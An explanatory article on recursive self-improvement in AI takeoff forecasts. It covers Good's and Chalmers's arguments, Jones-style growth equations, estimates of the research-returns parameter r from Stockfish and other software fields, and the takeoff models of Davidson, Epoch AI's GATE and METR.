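# Recursive self-improvement in AI takeoff forecasts

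## What do forecasters mean by recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. It matters most to forecasts of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level at important work to far above that level. Economists, AI companies and independent forecasters disagree about how strong the feedback is, and some forecasts leave it out.

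That one modelling choice can outweigh everything else in a forecast. Suppose two forecasters look at the same benchmark trend and agree that AI capability, on some measure, now doubles every year and that broad automation of human work is 30 doublings away. One extends the trend and forecasts automation in 30 years. The other assumes that each better system helps a little in building its successor, so that each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before, and forecasts automation in about nine and a half years. The numbers are invented, but the two-decade gap comes entirely from the feedback assumption, and it would be hard to tell the two forecasts apart using two years of noisy data.

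### Good's argument and its missing premise

The case for a feedback term goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the machines that came after them.

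The last step assumes, though Good doesn't say so, that each improvement is enough to produce the next. A machine slightly better at design than its makers will produce a slightly better machine, but the definition doesn't specify how much better or guarantee that the gains will continue.

The philosopher David Chalmers made the premise explicit in *The Singularity* (2010). He rebuilt the argument as a chain in which people create a machine significantly more intelligent than themselves, that machine creates another at least as far ahead of it, and so on up to superintelligence. The chain holds only if an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers named the "proportionality thesis". The thesis could fail because intelligence has a ceiling, because more intelligent systems are not always better designers, or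 because returns diminish. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10 per cent gain in one generation yields 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Compounded indefinitely, those gains would leave the machines about 21 per cent above where they started. The thesis does not have to hold for ever, because a hundred or so steps would be enough if together they reached superintelligence.

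Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, did most to spread the current name. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the term's origin unclear but say it plausibly began with Yudkowsky's writing of the 2000s, where it described a "seed AI", a program built to understand and modify itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that Yudkowsky meant growth in the capacity to improve, rather than better performance at a task. In a 2008 post, according to a summary MinibearRex shared on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky expected a process turned on itself either to flatline or to go "FOOM".

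Five years later, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the matter as an open question about returns. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. A reaction grows if each neutron gives rise to more than one new neutron on average, and dies away if it gives rise to fewer. In the Chicago reactor this average reached 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky disclaims any argument by analogy, but the example separates the return on each cycle from the time the cycle takes (the generation time), and AI forecasts need both. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the idea directly to AI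 research by defining a "reproduction number" for it. On this account, self-amplification starts when the feedback crosses a stability threshold, whatever level of intelligence the systems have by then.

### Three meanings now in use

In a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, economists who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, classified current uses of the term. Everyone they surveyed uses recursive self-improvement (RSI) to mean feedback from what models can do to how fast models improve, but people disagree about how much feedback counts as RSI.

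Some people count any amount of AI help with AI research as recursive self-improvement (RSI). Whitfill and Cunningham put the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk and LessWrong in this group. The philosopher Toby Ord also belongs in it. His *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) deliberately includes cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. By this standard RSI began years ago, since Ord's examples of AI helping with AI research include a more efficient method of matrix multiplication from 2022.

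Others use the term only when feedback is strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert sets three conditions: the loop is closed, each model brings bigger improvements than the last, and no friction builds up to slow the loop. Lambert agrees that today's models improve themselves, but he expects friction to keep all three conditions from being met, so he proposes calling the current process "lossy self-improvement".

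The most demanding definition requires full autonomy. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reserve the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, and add that "we are not there yet". Clark also uses a second definition. Cunningham (2026) notes in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Clark's June 2026 newsletter set this "maximalist" version beside a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies.

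Ord would say that RSI has begun, Lambert would say that it hasn't, and Favaro and Clark would say not yet, but none of them would be disputing a fact about present systems. The broad meaning is the most useful for comparing forecasts because it shifts the question from what counts as RSI to how strong the feedback is. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly defines RSI as AI helping with its own research and development, and treats full autonomy as the case most likely to become explosive.

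The word "self" is also ambiguous. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is, since the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. *From AGI to ASI* uses the word in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process feeds back on itself. A company that uses one model to help build a separate, better model therefore counts as recursive self-improvement, even if no program rewrites its own code.

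### Feedback, automation, acceleration and infinity

Because of this confusion Cunningham and colleagues drop RSI as a technical term and define four narrower ideas, which earlier writers often ran together.

A system has feedback when its outputs later become its inputs. Most technologies have some feedback. For example, engineers have long used computers to design computers. Forecasters can infer little about growth from feedback alone, because better AI may not help with the research tasks that hold development back, and more research may not produce better systems, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out.

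Cunningham and colleagues define full automation of AI research as the point at which AI can, on its own, make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at equal cost. This definition concerns what AI can do, so companies might still employ people at that point because adoption is slow or regulators require them to.

Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and compute. Full automation does not guarantee it, although Good wrote that it would "unquestionably" follow. A fully automated laboratory can still slow down if good ideas become harder to find faster than the AI researchers become better at finding them. Self-sustaining acceleration could also begin before full automation, if AI is helpful enough to a fixed human staff.

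The fourth idea is growth to infinity in finite time. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase "intelligence explosion" for this, though many writers use it for any very fast progress. Chalmers quotes a version that Yudkowsky published in 1996, in which AIs doing research double computing speed every two years of their own subjective time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit within four years.

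However, shrinking doubling times do not always mean that growth reaches infinity by a finite date. If successive doublings take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, progress eventually outpaces any exponential curve, but the total time grows without limit, so progress never becomes infinite. Ord argues that modellers have neglected this kind of growth because their usual equation has nothing between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity by a finite date. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. If an equation reaches infinity at some date, something it leaves out must take over before then.

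### What the forecasts measure

Forecasters measure takeoff speed in more than one way. Cunningham's survey of definitions includes an influential one, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano in 2018, based on the world economy. Under this definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Models of the feedback itself mostly track AI research and its products instead.

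Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that reaches the same level with half the compute is twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues use GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, as a reference point. By 2026, better algorithms had reduced the training compute needed to match its accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 times a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so using ten times the training compute with algorithms ten times as efficient gives a hundred times the effective compute.

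Forecasters often use two measures of capability itself. METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need to do them. For software tasks, Anthropic's essay gives a time horizon of about four minutes for its Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score, so researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

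Neither scale is natural in the way that metres are, and this affects the argument about acceleration. A time horizon that doubles at a steady rate makes an ever steeper curve when plotted in hours and a straight line when plotted in doublings. Chalmers noticed that Good's argument has this problem, because almost any measure of intelligence on which the argument works can be rescaled into one on which it fails. Several recent models avoid the problem by tracking algorithmic efficiency, which has a clear unit. But Ord observes that they describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour and leave out any rise in the intelligence of each worker, and for that reason reads them as something of a lower bound.

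### Software, chips and money

The feedback can work through software, chips or money, at very different speeds. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, which produce better AI on the same chips. In the chip loop, AI helps design or manufacture faster hardware. The computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec wrote equations for this loop decades ago, in which AI labour speeds up Moore's law, the regular doubling in the power of computer chips. In the money loop, better AI earns revenue, which pays for more chips and data.

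Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that the money route already operates inside individual AI companies, but they expect the larger economic loops to run more slowly than the research loop. The most abrupt forecasts rely on software improvements. In Yudkowsky's fast scenario, the AI can reinvest its gains at once because it does not have to wait for a new chip factory. Forecasters now use "software intelligence explosion" to mean a self-sustaining acceleration driven by better software alone, with the stock of chips fixed. A forecaster can reject that possibility and still expect feedback through hardware and investment over a longer period.

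### Why doubled productivity does not double progress

Uplift is how much more productive AI makes the people doing research or coding. The pace of progress is how fast AI capabilities improve compared with an earlier period. Companies find uplift easier to ask about. In a March 2026 poll of Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated about four times as much output with AI as without it, but that does not mean Anthropic's models were improving four times as fast.

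An algorithmic improvement might take ten months, with five months of researchers' work and five months of waiting for experiments to run on the company's chips. If AI doubles the researchers' productivity, their part takes two and a half months and the whole project takes seven and a half, so research runs a third faster. Even if the researchers' part took no time, the experiments would still take five months, so no increase in their productivity could more than double the speed. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports running into it when its engineers began to produce far more code and human review became a bottleneck.

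The gain in overall progress is smaller still, because better algorithms are only one source of progress. Suppose effective compute was growing ninefold a year, with a factor of three from extra training compute and a factor of three from algorithms. If doubling researchers' productivity speeds up algorithmic research by a third, algorithms contribute a factor of about 4.3 instead of three, and effective compute grows thirteenfold a year. Most models measure progress in doublings of effective compute per year, and by that measure it is only about 17 per cent faster.

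Real laboratories would adapt by having researchers spend their extra time on choosing and checking experiments, so that they get more out of each hour on the chips. Other effects reduce the gains. Ord describes the "stepping-on-toes effect", in which twice as many researchers working at once achieve less than twice as much because they duplicate one another's work, and Lambert expects the same of AI agents that all draw on similar ideas. Some of the extra output also goes into work that would otherwise not have been done. Anthropic's staff mention exploratory tools and long-postponed clean-up, which are useful but may do little for the next model. A forecaster who treats a fourfold uplift as a fourfold pace of progress will therefore assume a much stronger feedback loop than the survey answer supports.

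## When does the feedback speed itself up?

Most models of the feedback start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain long-run economic growth. It links the flow of new ideas to the number of researchers and to the ideas they already have. For AI, the stock of ideas is algorithmic efficiency, A, and L stands for the amount of research labour. In Ord's notation the equation is:

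dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. Whether the feedback can speed itself up depends on the two exponents.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures the stepping-on-toes effect. If λ is 1, researchers duplicate no effort, and doubling their number makes algorithms improve twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, doubling their number makes algorithms improve only about 1.5 times as fast.

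The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). If β is zero, a team of fixed size would improve its algorithms by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the growth rate falls by about 29 per cent each time efficiency doubles, and if β is 1, it halves.

For any β above zero, then, a human workforce of constant size makes slower and slower percentage progress. According to Ord, Jones suggested that technology kept advancing at the same pace because it also allowed the population, and so the number of researchers, to grow.

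### When AI does the research

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research labour equals compute multiplied by A. Substituting that for L gives:

dA/dt = δ × compute^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Percentage growth is now δ × compute^λ × A^(λ−β). Better algorithms have two opposite effects on it: they add AI researchers, which raises growth to an extent set by λ, and they use up the easier ideas, which lowers growth to an extent set by β. With compute fixed, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β. That is the same as saying that r, defined as λ/β, is above 1. (Ord gives the letter r to the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. The two numbers differ, but they pass 1 at the same point.)

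If r is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last. Progress never stops, but it falls behind any exponential curve. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant proportion, so efficiency in the equation reaches infinity at a finite date.

In each case a doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. The table gives the resulting times when λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months.

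| β | r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 times as long | 3.2 months | 3.7 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | Equally long | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.15 times as long | 21 months | 10.1 years |

Ten doublings make algorithms about a thousand times as efficient. With β at 0.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into about seven and a half years. Which side of the threshold β is on therefore matters enormously in the long run, but it matters little at the start, since the first three doublings take about 17 months with β at 0.5 and 21 months with β at 0.8.

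The value of r determines whether each doubling is shorter than the last, and λ affects how much shorter. With an r of 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last if λ is 1, but 87 per cent as long if λ is 0.3. Forecasters who agree on r can therefore still disagree about the speed of takeoff.

The equation also treats the feedback as continuous, although new AI systems arrive in steps. Ord shows that if every step takes at least some fixed minimum time, growth can still outpace any exponential, but it cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large the gain from each step.

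In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the threshold with a toy model in which research consists of writing papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling then takes longer than the last, so progress is fizzling out.

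Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers. The pair finishes it in a month and a half, and if the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress speeds up when each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before.

In the toy model, when research effort grows steadily, r is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles each time the field's total research effort to date doubles. It is about 0.6 in the version where progress fizzles and 1.7 in the version where it accelerates.

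### The same condition as elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues restate the condition so that it no longer depends on Jones's exact equation. They use elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. Progress in algorithms is self-sustaining when:

self-feedback + (response of research to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithms) > 1

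The self-feedback term is the effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones, apart from any help from more capable AI. The term in brackets covers the loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds more improvements. Its two elasticities multiply because the first effect leads to the second. For example, if one per cent better algorithms made AI two per cent more capable, and each per cent of capability sped up research by 0.3 per cent, the loop would contribute 0.6.

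In the AI version of Jones's equation, self-feedback is 1−β and the loop contributes λ. If λ is 0.6, their sum is 1.1 when β is 0.5 and 0.8 when β is 0.8, so the elasticity test gives the same results as the table. Cunningham and colleagues note that self-feedback alone is well below 1 in traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors. Acceleration would therefore have to come from the loop.

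The elasticity form allows the numbers to change over time, so progress can accelerate for a while and then slow when some part of the research stops responding. It also covers research that people and AI do together. Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition so that r times the response of research effort to AI capability times the response of capability to algorithms must exceed 1. Under full automation, on the assumptions above, the last two terms multiply to exactly 1, so r itself must exceed 1. While people still do much of the work, r has to be higher. If one per cent better algorithms added only a quarter of a per cent to total research effort, r would have to be above 4. An estimate of r slightly above 1 therefore applies to a future in which AI does all the research, and does not imply that acceleration has begun.

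### Estimating r from the history of software

Estimating r requires records of efficiency and research effort. The quickest method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compared this shortcut with more careful statistical methods and found that it can be badly wrong. It relies on both quantities having settled into steady growth. If a team stays the same size and keeps making progress, for example, its effort has not grown, so the division gives an infinite r even if ideas are getting harder to find.

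Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted its rating gains since 2013 into equivalent savings in computing time, which gave 255 measurements of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests the project completed each day on its shared testing platform. They then fitted a version of Jones's equation that allows for random jumps, because Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020 when it adopted a neural network to evaluate positions.

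The fit gave a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This r is slightly below the threshold of 1, but the standard error is large enough that the true value could be above it. Simple division would have given an r of 2.4, almost three times as high.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They began with a very wide range of possible values for r, from about 0.03 to 37.5, and narrowed it using that single observation. To measure effort, they counted how many people had published papers on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications.

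| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Period | Median r | 90 per cent range for r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test whether logical formulas can be true) | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

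All four median estimates of r are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1, and that estimate has the weakest evidence. Erdil and colleagues derived its two-year doubling time by combining the usual two-year doubling of Moore's law with a sentence in another paper's abstract, which says algorithms have had at least as much impact as hardware. The reinforcement learning figure measures how much data a system needs rather than how much compute. Computer vision is the closest of the four to today's language models, but its data still leave a substantial chance that r is below 1.

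The same paper also covers the United States economy from 1948 to 2014, where data are far more plentiful. Productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research input by 5.15 per cent, and the paper's preferred estimate of r was about 0.25. But the two series rose together so closely that 66 yearly observations were only about as informative as three for separating λ from β. The paper could not reject the hypothesis that λ was zero, which would mean that extra researchers had made no difference. The chess data passed this test, and the other four software fields had too few data to run it.

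*GATE*, a 2025 model of how AI automation could affect the whole economy, uses one such estimate, an r of about 1.25 for software from Erdil and colleagues. It assumes a λ of 0.4, which gives a β of 0.32, uncertain by about a factor of ten. Under full automation with fixed compute, those values would make each doubling about 5 per cent shorter than the last. The single figure of 1.25 puts the model above the threshold for acceleration, although the chess estimate is below it.

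Eth and Davidson adjusted the estimates upwards. They began with the 1.4 for computer vision and mentioned a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch AI that suggested a value at least as high for language models. As a looser check, they compared a median improvement of 28 per cent a year across many kinds of algorithm with growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, but the same method failed for chess, and they give the result little weight.

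They then argued that studies of training efficiency leave out two kinds of progress. The first is post-training enhancements, such as fine-tuning a finished model or giving it tools. Anthropic had informally estimated that these contributed about as much each year as better training algorithms, so including them might double r. The second is improvements that let AI do new things rather than the same things more efficiently, which might double r again. Their best guess for r, before allowing for a fixed supply of chips, was between 1 and 4. Both doublings are judgements, and without them the case for an r above 1 is much weaker.

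### Why data from human research may mislead

The most serious problem is that researchers gained computing power throughout the years these studies cover. An estimate that counts only people may attribute to them progress that came from more and larger experiments. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips would be fixed, and that source of progress would disappear. Forethought therefore reduces its best guess to between about 0.5 and 2. More efficient algorithms would offset part of the loss by reducing the computing power each experiment needs, but the threshold is well inside the revised range.

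The available data also mostly cover the compute needed to train AI, while the number of AI researchers that a set of chips can support depends on the compute needed to run them. The two can fall at different rates. For example, a method that lets a language model half the size perform as well halves the compute needed to run it, but cuts the compute needed to train it to about a quarter, because a smaller model also needs less training data. If all progress were of this kind, running efficiency would double half as often as training efficiency, and an r of 1.4 measured on training would be only 0.7 for the feedback loop. Forethought expects the two to improve at similar rates overall, since other techniques reduce only the compute needed for running. In one OpenAI study of image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15.

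Author counts are also a poor measure of research effort. In a new field, the number of specialists can grow much faster than the number of people doing related work, so r depends on which group is counted. Ideas may also come from neighbouring fields whose researchers aren't counted. Cause and effect may run the other way, because people move into fields that look promising. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this in the chess data but did not find one.

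Even a perfect estimate of λ for human researchers might not apply to AI, because λ reflects how those researchers divide up work and share results. Forethought expects AI agents to waste less effort, since they can copy themselves and share information in ways that people cannot, and this would make λ higher. If AI agents duplicate one another's work, as Lambert expects, λ would be lower. Historical data on human research can't show which effect is larger.

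Finally, r cannot stay constant forever, because any given set of chips can only do so much, and r must fall to zero as algorithms approach that limit. Forethought argues that the limit is probably far away. By its rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest AI training runs were approaching 10^26 by early 2025. If so, AI could become about a hundred times more efficient at learning before it matched people. This is evidence of room for improvement, but only weak evidence of how hard the improvements would be to find, which is what r measures.

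### How fast are algorithms improving?

For language models, r depends on the pace of algorithmic progress, which nobody observes directly. Researchers estimate how much AI has improved, subtract the improvement they would expect from extra training compute alone, and attribute the rest to algorithms. Economists measure productivity in much the same way. Any error in either estimate ends up in the figure for algorithmic progress.

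Cunningham and colleagues collect the main estimates of algorithmic progress. In 2024 a team led by Anson Ho estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, by a factor of three each year. Forethought reports the team's range as a doubling of efficiency every 5 to 14 months, or a gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. Later estimates cover the whole process of building a model, including the later stages of training. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and colleagues estimated that gain at 3.5 times a year, and in 2026 Ho estimated it at ten times a year.

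The estimates disagree partly because they include different things. Pretraining studies leave out post-training enhancements, which often improve performance in particular domains more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Estimates based on prices include too much. Forethought cites an analysis in which the cost of running a language model of a given quality halved every 3.6 months, or fell about tenfold a year, but cheaper chips and thinner profit margins account for some of that fall. Forethought chose a middle figure, in which efficiency doubles every six months for both training and running models, or increases fourfold a year.

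Algorithms may not improve at a single rate. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that pretraining algorithms had improved by 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year for the largest. This suggests that some of the benefit of better algorithms appeared only because companies were also training larger models, and might not appear if training compute were fixed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, that researchers may have concentrated on methods that work at large scale because they expected more compute, and might have found different improvements without it.

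The choice of growth rates alone can change the forecast. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calculation that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes r exactly 1. If effort triples but algorithms improve by only 2.5 times a year, r is about 0.8. If algorithms improve tenfold instead, r is about 2.1. The growth of effort matters just as much. If algorithms improve threefold while effort only doubles, r is about 1.6. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew by two to three times a year between 2023 and 2025, but those counts include people who do no research.

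These calculations also assume that effort and efficiency grow steadily, which would no longer be true if AI began to speed up research sharply. Better data would help in the meantime, because estimates of training compute have been uncertain for models released since 2024, and there are almost no public figures for how much AI companies spend on running AI systems for their own research. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish both figures.

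## Does it switch on or build up?

The condition that r exceeds 1 applies once AI does all the research, but it doesn't explain how research gets to that point. Some forecasters start their forecasts at full automation. Others let the share of research that AI can do rise step by step, so the feedback starts weak and grows stronger.

Eth and Davidson's Forethought report starts at full automation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that a second 2025 report, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, does the same. This assumption makes the mathematics much simpler because whether progress accelerates then depends only on r. While people still do part of the work, a modeller also has to specify which tasks AI can do, how fast it does them, and how much the remaining human tasks slow the rest.

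Starting such a model at full automation lets a modeller study what happens afterwards without first settling how long it takes to get there. Davidson clearly expects AI to have effects before it replaces the last researcher. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had already modelled the whole build-up, and in that model AI speeds up research years before it can do all of it.

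The simplification leaves out the build-up, which determines the starting conditions. Several years of partly automated research would use up some of the easier ideas. The number of chips matters too. Davidson notes that if AI able to do every task needed very little training compute, it might arrive before the world had enough chips to run AI researchers in large numbers.

### Davidson's gap between 20 and 100 per cent

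Davidson measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find the change profitable and could make it within a year if they gave it priority. There must also be enough chips to run AI in place of everyone now doing the work. At the 20 per cent point, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output, but actual use might lag far behind what was possible.

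He then treats takeoff time as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every task than AI that can do a fifth of them. His best guess is four orders of magnitude (10,000 times as much), and he considers anything from one to eight plausible.

The evidence for that distance is weak, as Davidson acknowledges. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons between brain size and IQ in people suggest one or two orders of magnitude. Partly automating a job can also be so awkward that companies wait until AI can do nearly all of it. In that case, AI good enough for the first milestone would already be close to the second.

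The speed depends on how fast algorithms improve, chips get cheaper and budgets for the largest training run grow. Davidson estimated an average speed of half an order of magnitude a year from human investment alone, which gives a crossing time of eight years. A more detailed simulation of investment raised the crossing time to 12 years. It fell to about five years when he let AI take over a growing share of research and other work.

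Davidson's simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, divides research into tasks, like the rest of the economy. If AI takes over half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of each. Output then doubles, as long as AI keeps up on its own half. Output can rise further if AI labour is so plentiful that extra work on the automated tasks partly makes up for scarce human work. Using Davidson's best guess about how well one kind of work can make up for another, automating 20 per cent of the tasks multiplies output by 1.2 to 2, automating half multiplies it by 2 to 8, and automating 75 per cent multiplies it by roughly 4 to 60.

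He ran the model 10,000 times with different parameter values. The median time between the milestones was 2.9 years, and the middle 80 per cent of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years. For tasks in software and hardware research alone, the median was 4.3 years. In many runs research is easier to automate than other work, so it passes its own 20 per cent mark earlier, when progress is still slow.

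The path to full automation in these runs is gradual but very uneven. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared it to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous and still terrifying. Ten years before AI could automate everything, software efficiency doubled every 2.9 years in the median result. Over the next five years an observer would have seen little change, as the doubling time fell to 2.4 years. It then fell to 1.2 years with two years to go, and to 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, with one year to go.

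If the compute needed for full automation is fixed, a wider gap means that AI becomes useful for research at a lower level of effective compute. It starts helping earlier, so full automation arrives sooner, even though the time between the two milestones is longer. Expecting a slow takeoff is therefore a reason to expect full automation earlier.

One part of the model resembles a switch. Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" when AI could readily automate about 6 per cent of tasks, and that spending then starts to grow much faster. The change is in investors' behaviour, while AI capability improves smoothly throughout. The model leaves out the possibility of a single jump in capability worth more than ten years of earlier progress, to which Davidson gave a probability of about 6 per cent.

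Some of the inputs are now out of date. Davidson deliberately assumed that, before investment rose, the efficiency of algorithms for training advanced AI would double only every two and a half years. Forethought's middle figure in 2025 was every six months. The method of dividing a distance by a speed has held up better than the three-year result.

### A straight line to full automation

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the group coded Davidson's model and ran its simulations. Epoch AI's own 2025 model, *GATE*, uses his gap and connects it to a fuller model of the economy. In *GATE*, better AI raises economic output, some of which pays for more chips and research.

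In *GATE*, the automated share of tasks stays at its starting level until effective compute enters the gap, then rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. If the gap is four orders of magnitude and the share starts near zero, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 25 per cent of tasks, and the fourth leaves none for humans. Full automation therefore happens at a definite level of effective compute, although the share rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase until then.

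The model also tracks how much AI labour is available for each automated task. The number of "digital workers" on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to do one person's work. Two systems that can do the same tasks can therefore have very different effects if one needs much more compute.

In *GATE*'s default setting, people who lose tasks to AI can move freely to the remaining tasks. A second setting keeps everyone in their original task, which makes the human bottleneck as severe as possible. In research too, automating half the tasks doubles the attention the other half receives only if people can switch tasks, as when a programmer whose coding is automated goes on to design experiments.

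### METR's S-shaped curve

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* covers AI research alone. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa published it in February 2026 as a simplified version of a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and cut its 33 parameters to eight. If A again stands for algorithmic efficiency, the two main equations are:

dA/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × A^(1−β)

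f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × A))^v)

The first is a version of Jones's equation in which f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Kwa divides human labour, L, by 1 − f because people work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If f is 75 per cent, the staff work on a quarter of the tasks, and each of those tasks gets four times as much labour. AI labour doesn't appear in the equation because Kwa assumes that AI does its tasks fast enough that they never delay the others. C is compute, and the exponents α and ζ measure how much extra labour and extra compute speed up research.

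The second equation gives the automated share. C × A is effective compute, and E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The exponent v sets how quickly better AI turns into more automation. The share follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute. The curve is steepest at 50 per cent and flattens towards 100 per cent without reaching it. Kwa chose this curve partly because it is the simplest suitable one. He also finds it plausible that, once AI does most of the work, each further gain in capability automates a constant fraction of what remains.

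| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency in January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Share of AI research automated in January 2026 | 25 to 50 per cent |
| Increase in effective compute that raises the share from 50 to 73 per cent | 4.5 to 67 times |
| β (how quickly ideas get harder to find) | 0.3 to 1 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's part of that sum | 12 to 35 per cent |
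| Human research labour | Doubles each year until 2029, then grows 10 per cent a year |
| Compute | Grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then more slowly |

At the starting rates, effective compute grows 13-fold a year. Davidson's four orders of magnitude would take about 3.6 years at that pace with no further acceleration. He estimates they would take eight years with human investment alone.

In the median simulation, AI automates 99 per cent of AI research in 2032. By 2035, most simulations have algorithms between a thousand and ten million times as efficient, and between 300 and 3,000 times as much research output. The date depends mostly on β and on how much extra capability each step of automation requires. Setting β at 0.9 delays the median to 2034, and a date after 2036 would require both a high β and slow automation. Kwa describes the parameter values as educated guesses. He also doubts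 that anyone could test the model on earlier years, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

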